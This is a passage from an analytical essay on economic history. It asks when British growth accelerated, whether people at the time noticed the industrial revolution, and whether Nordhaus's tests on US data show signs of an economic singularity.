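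The parameter α, which measures how strongly wages fall as population grows when productivity is constant, is estimated from the Black Death. Population collapsed and wages rose between the 1340s and the 1360s, and the sizes of those changes give an α of 0.7. At that value, wages should rise by about 62% if population halves and productivity stays the same. When population doubles without any change in wages, productivity must have risen by about 62%.

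By around 1630, wages and population had returned to almost exactly their 1300 levels, which suggests that productivity had hardly changed in between. After that, population and wages rose together. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. At the last two rates, productivity would double in roughly 350 and 140 years, respectively.

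The start date is uncertain. In the simple version, 1600 is the most likely decade, but the chance that growth began before 1680 is only 73%. Bouscasse and colleagues assumed a break in 1810 instead of searching for one, so their result can't confirm that productivity growth changed then.

Estimates of the growth rates have also changed. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) gave 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. By 2023, Bouscasse and colleagues had revised this to 3% a decade up to 1760 and 6% a decade from 1770.

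Most of the uncertainty about the nineteenth century concerns land. The simple version of the model estimates that productivity grew 19% a decade after 1810, fast enough to double in about 40 years. It assumes that land's importance in production, α, stayed constant, though coal was replacing energy from firewood and fodder grown on land. When Bouscasse and colleagues let α change, it falls from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. Population growth then lowers wages less, so much less productivity growth is needed to explain the same wages. They call the difference structural change, but acknowledge that others could call it productivity growth.

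### From 1,000 years to 15

Of the periods for which Crafts gives averages, Britain's output grew fastest from 1950 to 1973, at 3.36% a year. At that rate, output would double in 21 years, which is slower than the 15-year doubling time in the LessWrong commenter's claim.

World output doubled in 15 years only between 1960 and 1975, according to a list of doublings drawn from Brad DeLong's estimates. Counting back through that list dates the 100-year doubling to roughly 1760 to 1860. The classic industrial revolution, from 1760 to 1830, therefore falls entirely within that one slow doubling.

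A doubling time of 1,000 years has to halve about six times to reach 15. By Crafts's figures, Britain's doubling time was 104 years from 1700 to 1760 and 43 years from 1800 to 1830, which is one and a quarter halvings. Measured this way, the industrial revolution accounts for only about a fifth of the change, even in the country where it began. The commenter was right about the long run but attributed the whole acceleration to the industrial revolution.

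### When growth changed

One might expect the tests for structural breaks explained in the previous section to settle the date. The table leaves out breaks at the Black Death.

| Study | What it measures | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Crafts and Mills | Output per person | 1663, 1707, 1822 |
| Crafts and Mills | Total output | 1476, 1781 |
| Crafts and Mills | Industrial output | 1446, 1781 |
| Greasley and Oxley | Industrial output | 1780, 1851 |
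| Greasley, Madsen and Wohar | Broadberry's estimates, extended to 2011 | 1582, 1853 |

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, used Broadberry's annual figures. They chose the dates when the growth rate changed by eye, starting from his account of the period, and then checked that nearby dates fitted no better. Output per person grew by 0.03% a year before 1663 (doubling in about 2,300 years), 0.84% from then until 1707 (about 83 years), 0.27% until 1822 (about 257 years) and 1.03% after that (about 68 years).

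Growth in total output sped up about 40 years before growth in output per person did, because much of the extra output went to feed, clothe and house a larger population. The date of the industrial revolution therefore depends on which of the two is measured.

Greasley and Oxley (1994), in *Structural change and unit root testing*, used a different criterion, which was whether industrial output returned to its old path after a shock, such as a bad year, or stayed permanently higher or lower. They found that shocks behaved differently between 1780 and 1851 than before or after, and identified those years as the industrial revolution. Their later paper, *Technological Epochs and British Industrial Production, 1700-1992* (1996), again found that shocks lasted longer in the industrial revolution than in the twentieth century.

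Crafts and Mills replied that a large rise in trend growth is a better sign of an industrial revolution than how shocks behave. They also fitted a trend whose growth rate could rise and then fall, and found that industrial output did return to it. By this estimate, trend growth peaked at about 3% a year for industry in 1842 and 2.3% for total output in 1857.

The dates 1582 and 1853 come from the study by Greasley, Madsen and Wohar, who allowed exactly two breaks in more than seven centuries. Crafts and Mills call this analysis superficial. Still, respectable economists using much the same data have dated the first upturn to 1582 or 1663, and the main one to 1781, 1822 or 1853.

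Crafts and Mills also tried a method that needs no break dates. They drew a smooth trend through the whole series and calculated how uncertain its growth rate was. Output varied so much from year to year that no two periods' growth rates differed significantly by the usual standard. Taken literally, this meant nobody could rule out a return to zero growth, even in the nineteenth century. Crafts and Mills think this conclusion would be wrong, and get much smaller margins of error by assuming that growth stays constant between breaks. An observer at the time could not have checked that assumption. Like the break tests, the smooth trend was least reliable at the two ends of the series, so they left the first 30 years and the last 13 off their graphs.

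### Wages during the early decades

The economist Robert Allen found that wages lagged behind output in the early decades of industrialisation. He named the lag "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 blamed capitalism for the poverty of English workers. In the wage series that Bouscasse and colleagues use, real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while productivity rose. In Allen's series, the pause continues for a few decades into the nineteenth century.

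One explanation for the pause in wage growth is that factory owners kept most of the gains. Allen thinks that population growth was necessary for the pause, but that slow investment and the difficulty of replacing workers with machines also held wages down. Bouscasse and colleagues think that population growth alone could have caused most of the pause.

Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, challenges the idea that workers lost out to owners. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of wages. But he finds that labour's share of national income changed little, because wages kept pace with productivity when measured against the price of what workers produced. The two measures of wages can differ in this way if the goods workers bought rose in price relative to the goods they made. Broadberry and van Leeuwen's price series fits this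 explanation, since it shows farm goods rising in price relative to industrial goods from about 1780.

There was also little growth to share. Output per person grew by only 0.25% a year between 1801 and 1830, or about 7.5% in total, according to Broadberry and van Leeuwen's annual figures. Crafts's explanation therefore seems stronger than the one about owners, at least for those decades. A labourer who judged progress by his wages would have had little reason to suspect runaway progress, and he would not have been far wrong about the economy.

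### Bursts of growth that ended

Many societies have had a few generations of economic growth. In a 2002 article, Jack Goldstone used the word "efflorescence" for bursts of growth that faded. Under the Song dynasty, which ruled from 960 to 1279, China had a large iron industry, printed books and paper money, but growth did not continue through the invasions from the north. The Dutch had some of the highest incomes in Europe in the seventeenth century, but their economy then stagnated without any comparable disaster.

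In the model that Bouscasse and colleagues fitted to England, doubling people's incomes adds only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade, so population growth is slow to pull wages back down. A few centuries of modest productivity growth can keep wages high, and wages take centuries to fall back after that growth stops, so a hundred years of prosperity would not have shown that Britain had escaped this pattern.

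Britain's record up to 1780 looked rather like an efflorescence, a burst of growth that later fades. Output per person rose by about 45% between 1663 and 1707, then the growth rate fell by two thirds. Crafts's newer figures show output per hour worked falling very slightly between 1760 and 1780. An observer in 1780 with today's estimates might well have concluded that the period of fast growth was over.

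That observer would in fact have had much less to go on. There was no census until 1801, only excise accounts, trade figures, parish registers, and centuries of wages and prices. Casson and Fry (2011) tested wage and price series from 1264 to 1913 and found breaks in nearly half of them. The breaks were linked most closely to the Commercial Revolution, the earlier expansion of trade, and less closely to the industrial revolution.

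Milder recessions were a better sign. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *British business cycles, 1270-1870*, find that recessions tended to shrink after about 1670 as the economy became more varied. A century of smaller recessions would have suggested that Britain could survive shocks that had ended growth elsewhere, but it would not have shown that growth was about to speed up. The Dutch case also suggests that growth can fade without a large shock.

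Land rents were another possible clue. If more people and more capital are competing for the same land, rents should rise sharply. After 1760 they rose only modestly, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that the economy was becoming less dependent on land. An ordinary efflorescence lacked this change. However, an observer in 1780 would have had only 20 years of evidence, and the calculation also needs Feinstein's estimates of the capital stock, which date from 1988.

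Steam power would have been easy to underrate as well. Crafts estimates that it added at most 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, or about 1% over the 70 years. Anyone who saw in 1780 that coal and steam would matter must have reasoned from what engines might do, since their measured effect on productivity was close to zero.

Some historians doubt that the British case was so different. *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture* describes it as an "unexceptional discontinuity" in the history of a well-endowed island, which later scholars turned into a model for the world. That is a reasonable warning against assuming that the outcome was already inevitable in 1780. But growth continued and spread, so something distinguished it from earlier bursts of growth, even if nobody at the time could measure the difference.

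### The verdict under each definition

British growth during the industrial revolution was too slow to count as runaway. Even at its peak in 1857, trend growth was less than a tenth of Davidson's 30% threshold. It was also slower than growth in the 1950s and 1960s, so any threshold low enough to include the industrial revolution would also include the postwar boom.

The industrial revolution qualifies as acceleration. In Crafts's figures, growth in total output rises in each successive period, from 0.67% a year in 1700–1760 to 2.38% in 1856–1873, then falls to 1.86% for the next 40 years. On a fairly generous reading, the industrial revolution was therefore a runaway that lasted about a century and a half. This is generous because output per person grew much more slowly for most of the eighteenth century than it had at the end of the seventeenth.

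The evidence is mixed and doesn't prove that industrial growth was a self-sustaining chain reaction. Greasley and Oxley (1998), in *Causality and the First Industrial Revolution*, conclude that population, wages and technology drove industrial growth, while the expansion of foreign trade followed from it. That would fit a process with causes inside the economy, but it doesn't establish that each improvement led to more than one other. The feedback loop from income to population looks too weak in England to explain a sharp acceleration, and the shift from land to coal could have raised growth once without causing further increases.

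Growth figures can be used to estimate how much poorer people would have been if technological progress had been reversed. Britain's population grew about 2.5-fold between 1700 and 1830. With an α of 0.7, the 1830 population at 1700 productivity would have earned only about half as much per person as people did in 1700. This supports the LessWrong commenter's point that people had come to depend on machines, although much of the productivity growth came from other improvements. The figures don't settle whether anyone could have stopped further progress, even if reversing it was no longer possible.

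Output per person during the classic industrial revolution was surprisingly predictable from its earlier trend. Suppose that someone in 1760 had known that it had grown by 0.31% a year since 1700 and had assumed that this would continue. The forecast for 1830 would have been about 1% too low on Broadberry and van Leeuwen's annual figures, and about 12% too low on their ten-year averages. A forecast of total output would have been less accurate, because population grew much faster than before. For output per person, forecasts from the old trend became badly wrong only after 1830, when the classic industrial revolution had ended and growth rose to 1.22% a year.

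The only question still open about permanence is whether growth will end, and Britain has recently come closer to that than at any time since the eighteenth century. Output per hour worked was only 2% higher at the end of 2018 than in 2007. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have been 22% higher. Crafts calls the slowdown unprecedented, and the two and a half centuries of records available in 2007 contained no example of one like it.

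## What people living through the industrial revolution recognised

Historians often write that the industrial revolution began in the 1760s. Nobody could have known this at the time, because it depends on what happened later. A visitor to Lancashire in 1765 might have seen James Hargreaves's new spinning machine, but could not have known that an industrial revolution was starting.

The philosopher Arthur Danto called statements of this kind narrative sentences. Van den Akker, in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), explains that such a sentence refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. Danto's example was "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", which nobody could have known before 1648.

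More facts about their own time wouldn't have helped people recognise the industrial revolution. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who writes down everything the moment it happens, including people's thoughts. In May 1618 the Chronicler would have recorded that rebels in Prague threw three men out of a window, but couldn't have mentioned a thirty-year war, because nobody knew how long the fighting would last.

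*What did Danto show?* distinguishes two reasons why a description may be unavailable to people at the time. It may depend on events that haven't happened yet, as "the Thirty Years War began in 1618" did in 1618, or it may need a concept that nobody has thought of. Charles Darwin lacked such a concept in 1831, when he spent hours in a Welsh valley helping a geologist look for fossils and overlooked the scored rocks and stranded boulders left by a glacier. He understood them only years later. Both reasons prevented people in the 1760s from saying that the industrial revolution had begun.

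This proves that people lacked the label, but they could still have noticed rapid change. In 1814, after a meeting of the powers allied against Napoleon, the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, thought he saw "a great moral change coming in Europe". Historians now describe that meeting as a step towards the modern international order. Castlereagh couldn't have described it that way, but he noticed that something was happening.

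Danto's argument doesn't rule out predictions. Someone in 1765 could have predicted a century of growth, but only someone living much later could say that the prediction had been correct.

The argument matters most if a runaway is growth that never stalls, because even the Ideal Chronicler couldn't record the start of one.

### Three economists who expected growth to end

Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, calls the industrial revolution largely "imperceptible to contemporaries". An ordinary man in the 1790s knew that France was having a revolution, but would have been astonished to learn that he was living through another at home. Wrigley adds that the three greatest economists of the age, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, all dismissed the possibility of such a change.

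Smith did notice growth, though, writing in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that England produced much more than it had a century earlier. He thought people might miss this because progress is often so gradual that you have to compare distant periods to see it. Five years had seldom passed, he wrote, without some book or pamphlet claiming to prove that the nation's wealth was in rapid decline. Later estimates also suggest that growth in his time was gradual, with output rising by only 3 or 4% in five years.

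Smith also mentions steam engines in his book, in a story about a boy who had to open and shut a valve by hand. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine, so that the machine would work the valve for him, and went off to play. Smith told the story to show how workers improve their tools, and he didn't suggest that steam might change how long growth could last.

Adam Smith thought a country could grow only until it had acquired the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and situation allowed. Wages and profits would then be very low. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, describes how Smith used interest rates to judge how close a country was to this stationary state. Smith reasoned that returns fall as the good investments run out. The English government could borrow at 3% in peacetime and the government of Holland at 2%, so he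 concluded that Holland was close to its limit and England was further from it.

Low interest rates were a sensible indicator that an economy was running out of opportunities, and the Dutch economy had indeed stopped growing. But lenders also accept low rates when they have plenty of savings and trust the borrower, so a low rate couldn't show whether England was running out of opportunities.

Malthus argued in 1798 that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while the food supply could at best rise by a fixed amount in each such period. If both started at 1, population would reach 512 after 225 years and food would reach 10. His argument was ceasing to apply to Britain just as he published it. He also underestimated Britain's population, which he put at about seven million. The first census, three years later, counted about ten and a half million.

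Ricardo worked out in 1817 how growth would stop. Suppose ten labourers need 60 sacks of grain a year. On the best land they grow 100 sacks, which leaves 40 for the farmer's profit. As population rises, farmers have to use land on which ten labourers grow only 80 sacks, which leaves 20. Profit on the best land falls to 20 as well, because farmers compete for that land and its owner can charge the difference as rent. When farmers reach land that yields 60 sacks, there is no profit left and nobody has a reason to invest.

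Ricardo blamed this on "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land." He thought better farming could only delay the end of growth. According to *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth*, foreign trade was the only effective escape in his theory, and landlords blocked it by supporting taxes on imported grain. Parliament repealed those taxes in 1846, and Britain later imported much of its food.

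Wrigley thinks all three reasoned well about the only kind of economy anyone had known. He calls it an organic economy, because nearly everything came from plants and animals. Land provided food, wool, leather, timber and fodder for horses. Even iron depended on land, because ironmasters smelted it with charcoal, which came from wood. An acre of trees couldn't also grow wheat, so each industry that expanded made land scarcer for the others, which slowed further growth.

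Coal removed much of this limit. Wrigley estimates that the plants growing in Britain could capture at most the energy of 40 million tons of coal a year, and people could use only part of that. British mines already produced over 20 million tons a year in the early nineteenth century. By 1913 they produced 287 million, about seven times the maximum for plants.

Wrigley thinks historians should ask why growth didn't stop, more than why it sped up. Every earlier expansion had slowed or reversed. An economist relying on past experience would have predicted the same again, and would have needed to understand what coal was going to change to make a more accurate prediction.

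### Witnesses to rapid change

Wrigley's "imperceptible" seems too strong even for the 1790s. The physician Erasmus Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandfather, predicted in a 1791 poem that steam would soon pull barges, drive fast carriages and carry flying chariots, and he was right about the first two.

William Pitt, the prime minister, told the House of Commons in February 1792 that the country's prosperity came partly from machinery, but more from people reinvesting their profits. Capital grew at compound interest, he said, so its effects would be greater in future than they had been so far. In the same speech he said that the state of Europe gave unusually good reason to expect fifteen years of peace. Britain was at war with France within a year, and the wars lasted, with short breaks, until 1815.

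By the end of those wars, some observers were astonished. Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate who had been a merchant in Glasgow, wrote in 1814 that the speed at which manufactures had progressed over thirty years "exceeds all credibility". He attributed this mainly to steam engines and textile machinery. He also estimated national income for 1812 at about £430 million, but a figure for one year couldn't show how fast the whole economy was growing. By later estimates, total output was growing by less than 2% a year, while the industries that astonished him were growing much faster.

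Robert Owen, who ran a large cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland, wrote in 1815 that Britain had been essentially agricultural thirty or forty years earlier. He thought the spread of factories was changing people's character, mostly for the worse. But he also thought it likely that Britain's exports had peaked and would decline as other countries competed. Exports grew enormously over the rest of the century. Even with his knowledge of the cotton trade, Owen couldn't tell that it had decades of growth ahead.

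People in many periods have complained that everything is changing too fast, so astonishment alone is weak evidence. Colquhoun and Owen give stronger evidence because they named particular industries and compared dates about thirty years apart, the kind of comparison Smith had recommended.

In *Signs of the Times* (1829), the essayist Thomas Carlyle called the period the "Mechanical Age". Machines were driving craftsmen out of their workshops, but Carlyle was less interested in industry than in how people thought. He thought they had also begun to think mechanically, trusting in institutions and procedures instead of their own efforts. He opened the essay by complaining about the fashion for prophecy, and didn't estimate how far the change would go.

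### Macaulay's forecast for 1930

The boldest forecast came from the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay. Econlib's *Southey's Colloquies on Society* reproduces his January 1830 review of a book by the poet Robert Southey. Southey thought that the country was heading for ruin and that the English had been happiest just before the Reformation. Macaulay replied that labourers then had been glad to get barley bread, whereas even paupers now ate wheat.

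He then described Britain in 1930 as he imagined it. He added "We prophesy nothing", but he clearly meant the description seriously.

| Macaulay's picture of 1930 | What had happened by about 1930 |
|---|---|
| Fifty million people in "these islands" | About 49 million, including all of Ireland |
| People better fed, clothed and housed | Yes, and output per person had roughly tripled |
| Sussex and Huntingdonshire richer than the richest parts of Yorkshire's West Riding in 1830 | Almost certainly |
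| Machines based on undiscovered principles in every house | About a third of homes had electricity |
| Farms up to the tops of Ben Nevis and Helvellyn | No |
| No roads except railways, and no travel except by steam | No, since Britain had more than two million motor vehicles |
| A national debt that the country could easily pay off in a year or two | True of the debt of 1830, which about equalled a year's tax revenue, but the actual debt was over nine times as large, mostly because of the First World War |

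Macaulay did best on population and living standards, and worst on particular technologies. He expected his readers to think the forecast insane, but it didn't require growth to accelerate. Output per person triples in a century if it grows by 1.1% a year, and Crafts and Mills later put its growth after 1822 at 1.03%. He assumed that population growth would slow. At the pace of the 1820s, the islands would have had nearly 100 million people by 1930. Macaulay was right that growth would continue, but this doesn't mean he recognised a runaway in the sense of acceleration.

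He argued mostly from history. He wrote that if someone had told Parliament after the financial crash of 1720 how rich England would be in 1830, the members would have believed it about as readily as *Gulliver's Travels*. The country had also become richer almost constantly since 1790, despite a huge war, heavy taxes and mismanagement of the currency. He acknowledged that there had been pauses, but wrote that "the tide is evidently coming in."

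He made a good forecast despite exaggerating past growth. He thought that England's population had grown tenfold and its wealth a hundredfold, which would make people on average ten times as rich as their ancestors. Broadberry and colleagues' estimates imply that output per person rose only about threefold between 1270 and 1830.

### A stationary state, and a shortage of coal

When John Stuart Mill, the leading British economist of his generation, published *Principles of Political Economy* in 1848, he still expected growth to end. His reason, which Wrigley quotes, was much the same as Ricardo's. Manufacturers got their materials from the land, so they too would eventually have to work harder for each extra unit.

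Mill thought profits in a country like Britain were already within "a hand's breadth" of the level at which people would stop investing. Investment abroad, losses in commercial crises, cheap imports and better technology kept postponing the end of growth. He rather looked forward to it, because he disliked a society in which people trampled on each other to get ahead.

In the same book, Mill wrote that people's power over nature was growing without any limit he could foresee. He therefore expected technology to keep improving after population and capital had stopped growing, and hoped that people would use it to shorten their work. He thought output might soon stop growing even as knowledge kept advancing. Later estimates put British growth at that time near its nineteenth-century peak.

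Another economist, William Stanley Jevons, recognised that coal had freed Britain from the limits of its land, and worried that the country would run short of it. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he calculated that Britain's coal use was growing by about 3.5% a year, which doubles it every 20 years. If this growth continued, annual use would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to about 2,600 million in 1961.

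Jevons argued that Britain's coal use couldn't keep growing at the same rate. He calculated that if it did, the total used over about a century would exceed all the coal that a leading geologist thought Britain had within 4,000 feet of the surface. Long before then, miners would have to dig deeper, coal would cost more and British industry would lose its advantage.

Jevons also argued that there was a feedback in which more efficient engines made steam power cheaper, so people used more of it and burned more coal overall, although engineers had hoped the engines would save coal.

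Jevons was right that the exponential growth in Britain's coal output couldn't last. If output had kept growing by 3.5% a year, it would have reached about 500 million tons in 1913, compared with the actual peak of 287 million. But he was wrong about what would happen when the growth ended. Britain never ran out of coal, other countries mined their own, ships switched to oil, and the British economy kept growing after its coal industry began to shrink.

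### Butler and the loss of control

Samuel Butler, whom the LessWrong commenter cited, was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863. Machines did not yet dominate the country, whose first public steam railway opened that December.

Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants, and that people were helping them by choosing the best designs and building more of them. People were also spending more and more of their lives looking after machines. He concluded that machines would eventually rule the world and that people would be to them as horses and dogs are to people.

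Butler therefore proposed destroying every machine. He added that if his readers thought this impossible, that would prove their servitude had already begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of a remote country take similar advice and, after a series of compromises over the cutoff, destroy all machines less than 271 years old.

It's hard to know how much of this Butler believed. In 1865 he wrote another piece for the same newspaper that described machines as extra limbs that made people more capable. This makes him a doubtful example for the commenter's claim that clever people had believed in a loss of control before.

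He tested for control by asking whether people could give up machines, and answered that they couldn't. But an English village in 1300 couldn't have given up ploughs without starving, and few would say that ploughs had taken control. So an argument that would have worked equally well five centuries earlier could convince people that they had lost control, which the LessWrong objector treated as the sign of a runaway.

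### How the industrial revolution got its name

The term "industrial revolution" is older than most of this testimony. In July 1799 Louis-Guillaume Otto, a French diplomat in Berlin, wrote that an industrial revolution had begun in France. Danto's Chronicler would have had to leave out Otto's claim, because it was a prediction about where a few new factories would lead. France industrialised slowly over the following century, so the claim was premature at best.

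In the decades after 1789, French writers used the phrase "industrial revolution" to compare new machinery with their political revolution. The economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui applied it to Britain in 1837 and traced the change to James Watt's steam engine and Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery. Friedrich Engels used the phrase in his 1845 book on the English working class and wrote that people were only beginning to recognise the revolution's importance.

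Mill used the phrase "industrial revolution" in 1848 for the effect that foreign trade might have on an undeveloped country, not as the name of a period that Britain was going through.

English readers mostly learned the name "the Industrial Revolution" from Arnold Toynbee, a young Oxford historian who lectured on the subject in 1881 and 1882. He died in 1883, and his friends published the lectures the next year. Toynbee started the period in 1760 and thought its essence was that competition had replaced medieval regulations. When he gave the lectures, the classic period had been over for about fifty years, and more than eighty years had passed since the claim that "an industrial revolution has begun".

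### Foreseeing, noticing and knowing

The witnesses look very different depending on which of the three questions we ask.

| Question | Who comes closest | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Who foresaw faster change? | Erasmus Darwin and Pitt | Darwin foresaw inventions rather than growth, and Pitt didn't foresee the war |
| Who noticed it? | Pitt, Colquhoun, Owen, Carlyle, Macaulay, Mill, Butler and Jevons | Most of them judged from particular industries, because nobody had growth figures for the whole economy |
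| Who knew it would continue? | Pitt and Macaulay expected it to | Neither explained why Britain would escape the limits that had stopped the Dutch |

None of these writers predicted the industrial revolution before it began, and the earliest wrote when the first spinning machines were already in use. Noticing it was much easier than predicting it, at least from about 1790.

Pitt and Macaulay were right that growth would continue, but it is doubtful that they *knew* it. A Dutch politician in 1650 could have made Pitt's argument about compound interest, and growth in Holland stopped soon afterwards. Macaulay's answer to the Dutch example was that Holland had probably become richer since then, only more slowly than its rivals. But this supports the claim that peaceful countries don't get poorer, which is much weaker than the claim that they keep growing. If Wrigley is right, growth lasted largely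 because of coal, which neither man gave as his reason. Jevons did understand the importance of coal, and this led him to expect growth to stop.

### Why correct forecasts are easier to find

We remember Macaulay's forecast partly because so much of it came true. DigitalNC (1930), an archive of North Carolina newspapers, holds a page from 11 December 1930 that reprints the passage. An editor had reason to look it up that year because the forecast was about 1930, but a forecast that was badly wrong about Britain's population and living standards would have been less likely to be reprinted there.

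Suppose that 300 writers in 1830 had guessed at random whether Britain would grow, stagnate or decline. About 100 of them would have been right. A later historian who quoted only those 100 could make it look as if many people had foreseen what would happen, even though they had only guessed.

Macaulay was selective in his own argument. He began by reminding readers that Southey had thought the laws keeping religious dissenters out of public office would last for ever, and that Parliament had repealed them soon afterwards. Southey presumably made some better predictions, but Macaulay, as a hostile reviewer, had no reason to look for them.

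Historians also remember spectacular mistakes, such as Malthus's. A fairer sample would be people we remember for something other than their forecasts. Smith, Malthus, Ricardo, Mill and Jevons would all be famous economists whatever they had said about the future, and all five expected British growth to slow to a halt. Their agreement is better evidence than a collection of good quotations, but the five judgements aren't independent, because the later economists had read the earlier ones.

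Ideally, we would have a complete list of events, each rated by people at the time and again by historians much later. Nobody has such a list for the industrial revolution, but something like it exists for American diplomacy.

### Two million diplomatic cables

Risi, Sharma and three colleagues tested Danto's idea in *Predicting history* (2019), using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, the department's historians included 1,723 of these cables, or about one in 1,100, in an official record of American foreign policy.

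The diplomats hadn't rated the cables for historical importance, so the researchers estimated how important the diplomats thought each one was. They scored each cable on 22 labels, such as how secret it was and whether it was meant for the president or the secretary of state. Experts who had read hundreds of cables decided how much each label counted.

The score was somewhat informative. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution. In a sample with equal numbers of the historians' choices and other cables, the score separated the two groups well. But in the full collection, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to be among the historians' choices.

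The researchers also trained a computer model to act as Danto's Chronicler, using the text and labels of the cables from 1973 to 1978 and the historians' selections from them. They then tested both methods on the cables from 1979, 168 of which the historians had chosen.

| Method | Cables it picked as important | Of those, chosen by historians | Share of picks that were right | Share of the 168 it found |
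|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score based on diplomats' labels | 770 | 17 | 2% | 10% |
| Computer model | 200 | 27 | 14% | 16% |

Picking a cable at random gave about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being right. The diplomats' labels improved those odds about 42-fold, but 98% of their picks were still wrong. "I do think there's a kind of narcissism of the present," Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

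The computer model did better than it appears from these figures, because 83 of its 173 mistakes were about the same subjects as its correct picks. It still missed most of what the historians chose. One of its worst misses was an unclassified administrative cable about a rule against hiring gay people. Later historians saw the cable as part of an important change in gay rights, but in the 1970s it was hard to tell apart from a routine personnel matter.

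Risi and Sharma conclude that Danto was largely right. Their study is less relevant to whether people noticed the industrial revolution, because a diplomat had to pick out a few important messages from a huge number, whereas Owen only had to remember what his trade had been like thirty years earlier. The labels are also an imperfect measure of importance, since officials may mark a message secret only because a leak would embarrass someone.

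The study is more useful for asking who could have known that growth would last. The diplomats' labels, though unchanged, worked well when half the cables were important and badly when very few were. The same problem affects anyone who tries to recognise a rare kind of growth. Suppose that one boom in 50 lasts for centuries, and that an observer correctly identifies 80% of those but also mistakes 20% of ordinary booms for lasting ones. Out of 1,000 booms, the observer would correctly announce 16 as lasting and wrongly announce 196. Each announcement would have only about a one in 13 chance of being right, even though the observer judges individual booms fairly well.

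## Economic indicators built to detect a runaway in progress

People who noticed rapid change in nineteenth-century Britain mostly judged it from particular industries. Economists now get new figures every few months for output, wages, profits and investment across the whole economy. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, counts growth above 20% a year as a Singularity. He worked out how such figures should change if computers were about to cause one, then checked whether US figures were changing that way.

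Computing has become cheaper very quickly since 1940, but Nordhaus points out that the economy "does not run on bits alone." Making almost anything, including food, takes labour, energy and materials. Cheaper computing can cause runaway growth across the whole economy only if it replaces these other inputs.

### How the model produces acceleration

In Nordhaus's model, firms produce everything with labour and information capital, and people reinvest a fixed share of output. Growth in output is then

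g(Y) = θ[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − θ)g(L)

Here g is a growth rate, Y is output, K is the amount of capital, A is its quality and L is labour. If markets are competitive, the weight θ is capital's share of national income.

How θ changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If σ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, capital's share shrinks towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%. Because the economy can produce capital, more output funds more capital, which raises output further.

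The share can move slowly even when σ is above 1. In this kind of model, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share follows

θ/(1 − θ) = c(AK/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

where c is a constant. With σ at 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital per worker (AK/L) has to increase 32-fold to double the ratio. Suppose capital starts with a third of income and effective capital per worker grows by 15% a year. Capital's share reaches a half after 25 years, two thirds after 50 and 80% after 74.

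Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, a σ of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeds 200% a year, the upper limit of his chart. Labour gets a tiny share of output, but output is so large that wages are also growing by 200% a year in year 80.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson notes that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The feedback runs through investment rather than through better designs, as in Good's intelligence explosion. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially, much as Kurzweil claims for technology, but despite the name "Singularity", both output and its growth rate remain finite in every year.

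The 70-year figure is not a forecast. If capital earns 40% of income and all of it improves by 10% a year, the improvement alone adds four percentage points to annual growth, which is more than the US economy's usual total growth rate. But most real capital is things like buildings and vehicles, which improve far more slowly than computers.

### Six tests on US data

Nordhaus derived five tests from the model and added a sixth to check whether official statistics were hiding rapid progress.

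| Test | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Close to 1, with estimates on both sides | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
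| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, mainly because of software and research | Positive |
| Is hidden progress in computing showing up in other industries? | No broad acceleration in their productivity | Negative |

The first test is the most important but the least informative, because published estimates of the elasticity ranged from about 0.7 to 1.25. When Nordhaus assumed that technology had favoured neither capital nor labour, his own estimate for 1948 to 2014 was 1.08, which implies eventual explosion. Allowing for a steady bias towards one of them lowered the estimate to 0.66, which implies eventual stagnation.

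For the two positive tests, he extended the trends to see when they would reach the levels that accompany explosive growth in his simulation. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. At the recent pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach its corresponding level. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near."

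The sixth test responds to a complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss much of what technology companies produce. For example, a phone camera that cost about $20 to make was as good as a separate camera that sold for $100 to $200. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77% of information technology. If statisticians undervalued the computers that airlines use, for instance, airlines would seem to produce more from the same inputs, so their measured productivity would jump. But between 1987 and 2014, productivity growth stood out only in the computer and electronics industry itself, at 8% a year.

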